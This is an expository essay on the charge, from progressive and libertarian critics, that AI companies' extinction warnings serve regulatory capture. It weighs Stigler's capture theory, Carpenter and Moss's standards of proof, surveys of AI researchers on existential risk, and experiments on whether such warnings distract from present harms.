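# Progressive and libertarian versions of the charge that AI safety warnings serve industry capture

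## What regulatory capture means and who makes the charge

Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation, by design or in effect, to serve a regulated industry or its leading firms instead of the public. Since 2023, critics of the largest artificial intelligence companies have charged that warnings of AI catastrophe help bring it about. They argue that executives gain influence over the rules by telling legislators that their own products could cause human extinction. The charge comes from two groups that agree on little else. Critics on the left want governments to bring the companies under stronger public control, while venture capitalists and libertarian policy advocates want governments to regulate AI development less. Both groups rely on a theory of regulation that is more than fifty years old, and scholars of regulation have since adopted much stricter standards for proving capture.

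### Stigler and the acquisition of regulation

The theory has roots on both the left and the right. The New Left historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1963 that big business had shaped the American reforms of the early twentieth century to suit itself. The version that became standard came from George Stigler, a free-market economist at the University of Chicago. His *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) held that regulation as a rule "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but readers have associated him with it ever since.

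Stigler began with the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. An industry can ask the state for money, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler used American quotas on imported oil to explain why industries so often want something other than money. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but a cash subsidy draws newcomers, and the existing refiners would have had to share it with them. From this he derived the general hypothesis that any industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it. A cost or rule that a new competitor must overcome, and that protects the firms already in the market, is called a barrier to entry.

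Democracies grant such favours because each producer gains a lot, while each consumer loses too little to notice most of the time. ProMarket (2021), the magazine of the Stigler Center in Chicago, explains that Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson's point that a compact group finds it easier to organise, lobby and pay for campaigns. For evidence he used the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads. Limits were tighter where railroads ran short hauls, the business most exposed to competition from trucks, and looser where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. These three factors accounted for half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana went further, allowing 14,000 pounds for a truck that served one railroad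 station but 7,000 for one that served two and so competed with the train.

Stigler thought that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does, which fits poorly with how people now use his work. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 percent. His theory predicts that an industry will shut out newcomers, but not that its largest firms will always use the state against existing small competitors.

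His best-known example is the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), the agency that set air fares and assigned routes between American cities. By 1971 the board had not let in any new trunk airlines since federal regulation of the business began in 1938. Continental Airlines, an existing carrier, spent eight years seeking permission to fly between Denver and San Diego and finally sued, as Gregory Navasarkian (2022) recounts in *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector*, a history for the Law Library of Congress. Senate hearings under Edward Kennedy in 1975 concluded that Congress should curb the board's powers over prices and entry. Congress did so in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984. The government kept its rules on passenger safety and pilot certification. Market regulation could therefore be removed from aviation without removing safety regulation. Separating the two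 would be harder in AI, where a single licence could control both market entry and safety.

### What it takes to prove capture

Stigler inferred what a regulation was for from who gained by it. The weakness of that method is that every regulation benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. Even ProMarket, in a reappraisal of the article at fifty, faulted its most famous line for overclaiming. David Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, called the whole idea "much-abused" and asked for more rigour. The fullest attempt to supply it came from two Harvard scholars, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They define capture as the result or process by which regulation "is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself." Whoever alleges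 it should be able to show three things:

- an account of the public interest definite enough that evidence or argument could refute it;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Critics usually skip the last item and offer a motive instead. The older literature often cites an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had set up the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, while the supervision was almost entirely nominal. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter proves only that one man with a stake in the matter expected the commission to become compliant. Similarly, when an AI executive welcomes a regulator,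 that is evidence of a hope or a strategy, but capture also requires a rule to be written and bent in the industry's favour.

Even the CAB falls a little short of this standard. Carpenter and Moss rank it as the American case that comes closest, but find that proof of the airlines' own part in the board's decisions "remains elusive." The evidence is weaker in other classic cases. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers blamed the quiet influence of established stations. Moss and Carpenter report in their *Conclusion* to the same volume that a closer look at the record turned up essentially no evidence of this, and that listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

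### Capture that removes rules

In all of these cases, critics suspect that firms wanted a rule. Carpenter and Moss call the opposite result corrosive capture, in which firms weaken or block rules that would have served the public. It can take the form of weak enforcement, of firms choosing the most lenient regulator available, or of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In their example of preemption, from the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal bank regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the federal thrifts and national banks they supervised. These lenders escaped the state rules even though no legislature had repealed them. Carpenter and Moss offer this as a plausible case of corrosive capture and do not claim to have proved it. They add that deregulation by an elected legislature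 is less likely to meet their definition than deregulation by an agency.

Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is probably now the more common kind, because most modern regulation concerns health, safety and the environment, and firms mostly want less of it. This matters for AI because capture theory, often used to argue against regulation, also covers deregulation.

Moss and Carpenter use simple algebra to define how bad capture must be before a rule should be repealed. Let B be the rule's benefits, K its costs, C what capture takes away, and η the smallest net benefit that would justify the rule. Capture is weak if B − K − C is at least η, and strong if it is less. If a rule has benefits of 10 and costs of 4, and η is 1, capture can take away up to 5 before the public would be better off without the rule in its present form. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare,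 and that repairing a rule is therefore usually better than repealing it.

In the case of AI, much of the disagreement is about B, which depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a rule would reduce that likelihood. Someone who thinks the danger is near zero will see strong capture in almost any costly safety rule that favours a large company, but a person who thinks the danger is serious can concede that the rule favours the company and still want to keep it.

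### How the charge reached AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the term applies to newer models as the technology improves. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Harms such as discrimination and fraud can be grave for their victims, but humanity can recover from them. AI safety regulation means rules meant to prevent severe harm from frontier models. These rules range from reporting duties and tests to outright limits on development.

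Licensing, which requires a developer to get the government's permission before developing or releasing a model, is among the stricter forms of regulation. Proposals often exempt developers below a threshold of computing, spending or revenue. Open-weight models pose a problem for these schemes because their developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers a model has learned. Other people can then download and run the model, whether or not its data and code are public, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

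The charge became common in May 2023. On 16 May Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license the most capable systems, with safety tests before release and independent audits. *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the official record, shows that he suggested a computing threshold as the easiest place to draw the line and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, not on startups or open-source developers. Senator Dick Durbin marvelled at large companies that "plead with us to regulate them." Axios, in *AI leaders* (2023), described the industry as "practically begging" for rules. On 30 May, Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* along with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Its single sentence called reducing the risk of extinction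 from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) counted more than 350 scientists, researchers and executives among the signatories. The same day, the Los Angeles Times, in *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023), recalled its columnist Brian Merchant's view that talk of apocalypse served Altman's marketing. It also reported speculation by the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz that the publicity about AI's dangers might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. The newspaper itself drew a comparison with social media companies such as Facebook, which had asked for regulation and then taken part when legislators wrote it.

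### One premise, two arguments

Two camps that were already at odds took up the charge. *The Stories We Govern By* (Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, 2025) compares their outlooks through one representative text each, so the comparison is only a rough one. It uses the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, to represent the critical scholars. The institute puts the needs of marginalised communities first and defends refusing harmful systems even when they are feasible. This camp also includes the AI Now Institute, which studies corporate power in AI, and antimonopoly or neo-Brandeisian thinkers, who follow Justice Louis Brandeis in holding that law should limit concentrated private power itself, not only high prices.

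Oldenburg and Papyshev chose the manifesto of the investor Marc Andreessen to represent the other camp. Andreessen credits markets and technology with nearly all progress and sees regulation as an obstacle to it. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, advocates for startups under the name Little Tech. David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's AI czar, is another leading voice. In September 2026 he wrote that if the big laboratories insisted on a regulatory framework of their own, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture." Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, quoted him with approval in *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) in The Alpena News, and cited the CAB as precedent without mentioning Carpenter and Moss's doubts about it.

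The progressive and libertarian arguments differ, but both start from the premise that companies building frontier models, and their investors, promote fear of AI catastrophe and stand to gain from it.

- The progressive argument adds that the fear deflects accountability, because it turns legislators toward a speculative future and away from surveillance, biased systems and the exploitation of workers today. Governments should therefore impose binding duties on the companies now.
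- The venture and libertarian argument adds that the fear produces rules that crush startups, because an audit or a licence is a fixed cost that a rich company absorbs and a small one cannot. Governments should therefore decline to pass such rules.

The shared premise fits some of the people who gave the warnings better than others. Altman had an obvious stake, but Geoffrey Hinton, who also signed the extinction statement, had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. The industry was also divided. At the Senate hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM said she did not think a new agency was needed. The premise also leaves open whether the danger is real, since a true warning can still be profitable.

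The two second premises are compatible, because a rule can be too weak to restrain the market leader and still too expensive for its would-be rivals. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified beside Altman and supported licensing, combined both in one warning. He told the senators that an agency risked regulatory capture, a show of action, like greenwashing, in which nothing really happens and "we just keep out the little players." Altman had just raised the concern about smaller companies himself, describing a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't."

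The camps reach opposite conclusions because they disagree, usually without saying so, about whether government can regulate a powerful industry without serving it. The libertarian conclusion depends on something close to Stigler's view that industry acquires regulation "as a rule." If capture is the normal fate of regulation, a new AI agency will end up working for OpenAI and Anthropic whatever its founders intend, and it is safest for Congress not to create one. The progressive conclusion depends on the later view of Carpenter and Moss that capture comes in degrees and that good design can hold it off. Otherwise, the companies would capture the public authority that the left wants to set over them.

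## Whether the charge concerns motive or effect

Both camps hold that AI companies spread fear and profit from it. This can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence, and critics often switch between them. They may mean that executives voice fears they do not hold (insincerity), that executives hold the fears but favour the rules that suit their companies (self-interest), or that safety rules would help the leading companies whatever anyone intends (effect).

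| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Private messages in which executives dismiss the dangers they describe in public | The same fears on record from before they had anything to gain, or warnings that cost them money |
| Self-interest | Support for rules that burden rivals, with opposition to equally protective rules that burden their own company | Steady support for rules that cost their own company more than its rivals |
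| Effect | Smaller developers leaving the market, or never entering it, because of the cost of compliance | New developers entering as before, or the leaders bearing most of the cost |

Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture requires that someone sought the advantage, but it does not require anyone to lie. An airline executive in the 1950s could have sincerely believed that price wars endangered passengers and still have gotten the Civil Aeronautics Board to favor the airline.

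### Alexander's case against insincerity

By the autumn of 2026 the companies' warnings had grown more dire, and some of their leaders were calling for a coordinated slowdown. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) listed the motives that cynics saw behind these statements. Some thought the warnings were advertising, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. Others thought they were a distraction from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular explanation was regulatory capture, in which the public comes to trust only a few well-connected companies with such a dangerous product.

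Alexander called all of these stories "clearly false". He argued that experts with no tie to the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". Anyone can check the first two claims against existing records, but the third is a judgement about what a sensible executive would try.

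### The survey of AI researchers

Alexander relied on the 2024 edition of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI for the views of independent experts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and her colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Alexander describes them as mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted safety research prioritized more.

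AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey gives each respondent one of three versions of the question at random. The general version asks how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second asks only about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI, and the third adds a limit of 100 years. A researcher who answers 10 percent may therefore be thinking mostly of a future in which people survive but permanently lose power. Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability.

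The 2023 edition was larger, with 2,778 respondents. The 1,321 people who received the general question gave a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Individual answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Depending on the question, 37.8 to 51.4 percent of respondents gave an answer of at least 10 percent (*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, 2025). Alexander's "over half" for 2024 is therefore near the top of the earlier range or above it.

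Most of the people invited did not answer. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 18,459 of the 20,066 emails sent reached a working address, and that 15 percent of those recipients replied. For 2024, AI Impacts mentions tens of thousands of people who did not take part, which suggests a response rate below 10 percent. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate how worried researchers are. Self-selection can have a large effect. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put a very similar question to their audience, the mean answer was 50.5 percent.

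Grace's team took precautions against this. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, the team paid respondents $50 each, and about 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it. The best check comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 percent, and people with so little interest in the subject are unlikely to have joined to warn about AI.

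None of this makes the numbers good forecasts. In 2023 the median answer was 10 percent for the version of the question about losing control and 5 percent for the general version, although the general version covers every case that the other does. In a different study, people who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* against taking expert predictions as a reliable guide to objective truth. Despite that warning, headlines announced a 5 percent chance of doom, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised them.

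However, the forecasts do not need to be accurate to test whether the fear is sincere. The survey is enough for that purpose because it shows that many researchers with no frontier company to promote hold the fear. It gives weaker support to Alexander's statement that outsiders are "just as" concerned. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 the medians for researchers in industry and in academia were both at least 5 percent, but this does not show that they were equal.

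Independent experts also worry about many AI risks besides loss of control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them which three kinds of AI risk concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent and the centralisation of power second with 23.5 percent, while 21.6 percent chose dangerous capabilities. Grace's questions looked much further ahead than five years, but the answers show that fear of AI and fear of the companies that control it are both common among experts.

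### People who left, and Amodei before Anthropic

The other people Alexander cites gave up a position or money to issue their warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, after leaving Google, put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10 and 50 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which could have cost him $2 million in equity. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that by September 2026 Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Alexander also notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he is not worried.

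That same month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, probably giving up millions of dollars in equity. His announcement, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), said "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon added that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, these executives understate their fears in public, the opposite of what one would expect if their warnings were insincere. This is only one man's testimony, but he was in a position to hear what executives said privately.

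People who left AI companies give risk estimates similar to those of people who stayed. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave more than 10 percent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. All three chose to speak, so their estimates cannot be taken as representative of their colleagues' views. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that no data support such percentages. Her objection is to the numbers and would hold even if Hubinger sincerely believed his estimate.

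Alexander documents the case of Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic. On 27 October 2013, Amodei joined a discussion of strategy with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the danger of superintelligent AI. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and MIRI (2014) listed him as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell opens by saying that he, Amodei and a third guest often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy. MIRI edited and paraphrased the text, so it is poor evidence for Amodei's exact words, but it is good evidence that he took the subject seriously enough to argue about it when he had no product to sell.

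By July 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI, then still a nonprofit. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he worked mainly on safety, in a team that so far consisted of himself and Christiano. He hoped the organisations building AI could be brought to cooperate as their number grew. Alexander cites a New Yorker account in which Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, that year. Hedley proposed to OpenAI's executives a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money.

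The claim that Amodei is insincere, and invented the danger to protect Anthropic, looks very weak because he was discussing it years before the company existed. This doesn't show that other executives are sincere, since they have their own histories, and his having long held the belief doesn't prove that he is candid every time he states it.

### What critics can answer

Critics can grant all this and keep much of their case, because people can sincerely hold beliefs that also profit them. A writer in the technology magazine Reboot argues that alignment work, the effort to make models behave as people intend, mostly solves the problem of "building a product that people will pay for." A researcher may do that work to prevent extinction and still improve the product. Similarly, Hedley's coalition might have slowed a dangerous race, and it might also have let the first laboratories set terms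 for later ones. Brockman's reaction suggests that at least one executive intent on winning saw no such advantage in it. This reply replaces the charge of insincerity with one of self-interest, and the main evidence on self-interest is what the companies have lobbied for.

A subtler objection is that a company presenting itself as the careful builder of a dangerous technology will select for people who already think the technology dangerous, because those who find the idea silly will work elsewhere. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatures show that concern is widespread among staff, but selective hiring would produce them as readily as independent judgement would. Amodei's early record does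 not answer this objection, since selection also favours founders who already believed in the danger.

Kohout (2026), in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, draws on experience in the industry to make a related argument, that the warnings are a product of ideologies that pervade the tech world. On this account, the people giving the warnings believe them, but the evidence on where that belief comes from is ambiguous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The paper suggests that sceptics do not know the arguments, but a critic could answer that people who already fear AI are the ones who study AI safety. Even if they are, that does not show their belief is false. Vaccines work, even though people who go to work for a vaccine manufacturer probably believed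 in them beforehand.

Some critics doubt that academics are independent, because companies fund part of their research and hire their students. The objection is reasonable, but it is unclear which way the money would bias them. A company that wanted light regulation would do better to fund professors who are calm about AI than ones who are alarmed. Comparing academics who have industry funding with those who don't would help settle the matter, and comparing industry with academia is no substitute. AI Impacts faces a similar suspicion because its affiliations connect it with the AI safety community. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please funders, and that the team spent much of the money on payments meant to reduce bias.

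### One rule under all three claims

A safety rule can help large companies whatever its supporters' motives. Suppose a law requires every developer of a frontier model to pay for an independent audit costing $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on the audit, while a startup with revenue of $40 million would have to spend half. The startup would close, and its customers would move to the large company.

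Suppose the large company's chief executive has feared AI since 2013, and professors with no industry money drafted the law. The startup still closes, because the fixed cost is too large relative to its revenue. Alexander's evidence, even if it were complete, would not change this, so his verdict that the capture story is "clearly false" holds at most for the version about motives. Conversely, if the legislature exempts developers with revenue below $500 million, the startup survives even if every executive who testified for the law was lying.

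The startup's closure is also not evidence for or against the danger. The startup would pay the same bill and close on the same day whether the audits cut the chance of a catastrophe over the next decade from 2 percent to 1 percent or the chance was zero all along. In Moss and Carpenter's algebra, the loss of a competitor is a cost of the rule and the reduction in danger is a benefit, and measuring one does not measure the other. A legislature that took the danger seriously and wanted to keep the startup could exempt it, or pay for its audit with a levy on the largest companies. If small developers can also build dangerous models, the levy would be better, because an exemption would leave those models unaudited.

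## The progressive argument that extinction warnings deflect accountability

A chief executive who sincerely fears extinction can still draw legislators' attention away from what the company does today, and progressive critics object to that effect. Many of them work in AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and the poor treatment of the people who label training data. Their argument has four premises:

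1. The public, the press and legislatures can attend to only so many problems at once.
2. Talk of future extinction takes some of that attention from harms that AI systems cause today.
3. Talk of extinction treats AI as an agent with aims of its own, and so hides the companies that build, sell and use it.
4. A danger that only advanced developers seem to understand makes those developers the natural experts on the remedy.

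These premises support the critics' demand for binding rules now, but the demand could still be justified if one of them were false. Even if talk of extinction took no attention from other issues, it could still obscure the companies' responsibility or make them the government's advisers.

### The critics' texts

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. The letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which argued that large language models amplify social bias, damage the environment and stitch words together without reference to meaning. Within days four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute. Their *Statement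 from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argues that the harms are already present and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems." They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to tell real media from synthetic. But Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and steered discussion toward imagined "powerful digital minds".

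A pause would have hurt OpenAI, the company in the lead, so the letter was an odd way to pursue industry capture. The reply makes more sense as a criticism of how the letter described the problem, and that criticism holds no matter who wrote the letter.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, blamed the companies more directly. She had organised Google employees against a military drone contract before leaving in 2019. In May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, she argued in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* that such warnings distract from the control a handful of corporations have over the technology and whom it serves. Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker replied that present harms can be existential for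 the Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers who suffer them most. They disagreed about whether to put threats to people's lives and livelihoods, which she called existential, before the threat to the species that Hinton meant.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies flawed and discriminatory AI, offered a more modest account of the companies' motives. If the technology giants must be the villain in some respect, she told the journalist Garrison Lovely, they "would prefer for it to be abstract and long-term in timeline." Her account does not require the companies to have plotted anything, since a company that expects criticism anyway has reason to welcome the kind that leads to no lawsuit this year. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* notes that Sam Altman signed the extinction statement while the European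 Union was preparing rules on privacy, copyright and police use of AI, and shortly after he had suggested that OpenAI might leave Europe because of them. This timing is consistent with the theory that the warnings deflect accountability, but also with Altman sincerely believing the warning and separately disliking the European rules.

*The AI Con* (2025), by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, extends the argument to a whole industry of hype. Bender and Hanna describe "doomers", who fear AI, and "boosters", who sell it, as two sides of one coin. In an interview with KQED, they questioned the idea that AI is inevitable. According to a 2025 netwars review of the book, they think doomers promote AI safety with "fake scenarios" meant to frighten people. In a passage that Eye magazine quotes, they ask why people who say they care about humanity's future are not working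 as hard as they can to cut carbon emissions. They see a rush toward larger models that use more energy instead.

Bender and Hanna's low opinion of the technology is the weakest part of their case in *The AI Con*. The Publishers Weekly review quotes the claim that "the AI project has always been more fantasy than reality". They finished the book in late 2024, and models have improved greatly since. Other sceptics had already made the same mistake. Lovely recalls Yann LeCun's claim in January 2022 that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT soon got this right. The AI ethicist Kristian Lum warned her own field in 2023 that it was endangering its credibility by calling language models snake oil.

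The harms on the critics' list do not depend on that opinion, because a capable model can discriminate too. But capability does affect whether extinction warnings are a distraction. Whittaker has called existential risk a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and the mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, accepts that if she is right, society should spend its resources elsewhere. If the danger is real, he argues, work on it is essential and efforts to silence that work are misguided. Häggström says he mostly sympathizes with AI safety, but his argument holds whichever side one takes. Proof that extinction warnings take attention from present harms would therefore not show that they take too much.

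### The harms and the rules

Hanna and Bender list AI's harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Police arrest the wrong people after relying on AI tools. Algorithms discriminate in housing, criminal justice and health care, and management software helps employers steal wages. Companies train models on the work of artists and writers without paying them, and hire gig workers to label traumatic material at low pay. Employers lay off staff, then rehire them for less to correct the AI's output. Most of these harms have a definite victim and a company or public agency that could be held responsible. Prosecutors or regulators could begin pursuing them under ordinary law, which is one reason the critics resent the attention given to a catastrophe that has not happened.

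The critics propose measures that would burden companies now, without waiting for a model to cross a threshold of danger. The 2023 reply called for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. In an interview carried by Malay Mail (2023), Whittaker favoured privacy laws that limit how much data companies may collect, which would also leave less data for training larger models. She put as much hope in unions, such as those of the Hollywood writers and actors who were demanding limits on generative AI at work. In her view, meaningful regulation will come only when the people most at risk build enough power to demand it. *AI Harms Are Already Here*, from the research institute Data & Society, proposed starting with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles that the White House published in October 2022, and backing them with real enforcement.

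### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the fullest defence of the premise about attention in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so public discussion gathers around a few subjects. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so not everyone who makes the argument opposes the large companies.

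Whether fear of extinction crowds out other fears about AI is an empirical question, and Häggström points out that the effect could go either way. If people have a fixed amount of concern about AI, worrying more about extinction would leave less for bias. But extinction warnings might also make people take AI as a whole more seriously, which could increase concern about bias too.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments on this between February and June 2024 for their paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through the survey company Prolific and balanced the samples by ideology and gender. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Depending on their group, participants read five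 headlines with opening lines about AI's existential threats, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table gives the estimated effect of the existential headlines in scale points. The P value in brackets is adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

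| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause existential harm, 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability to cause immediate harm, 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
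| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimated effects on ratings of immediate harm were also positive, although only the one in Study 1 was clearly distinguishable from zero. If people had a fixed amount of attention to give, these ratings should have fallen, so the results look more like spillover than distraction.

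The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. Critics could fairly cite it. The third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one drawn at random, found no such drop. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, so a fall of nearly 0.2 points is possible, but one as large as in Study 2 is unlikely.

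Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated immediate harms as more likely, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. Her wording fits the data better than the paper's title does. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, went further and called the distraction claim untrue.

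Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Häggström reports a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which people who had first encountered AI safety concerns became more willing to support action on AI ethics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign groups, doubt that extinction messages hold the public's attention at all. They argue that such messages have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote before the dire warnings of autumn 2026, which may have changed how the public responds.

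### Legislators' time and money

Survey experiments cannot settle whether extinction warnings draw legislators' attention away from present harms such as bias. A participant can rate extinction an 8 and still rate bias a 9, but a Senate committee that spends a morning on rogue AI cannot use that morning for another subject. Its staff can draft only so many bills, and a foundation cannot give the same money to two groups. The participants were also members of the public who had read five headlines once. Years of lobbying and press coverage might affect a senator differently, by changing which witnesses the committee calls and what counts as an AI bill. Testing for these effects would require committee calendars, witness lists and grant records from before and after the spring of 2023.

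The limited evidence is mixed and comes mostly from 2023 and 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told agencies to address discrimination, privacy and fraud as well as severe risks, which suggests the government had not forgotten present harms. However, its requirement to share safety test results applied only to models that were probably larger than any developers had trained by then. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which sees concentrated corporate power as the main danger, called such size thresholds a "massive carveout". In Britain, the House of Lords sided with the critics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* reports the Lords' warning that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

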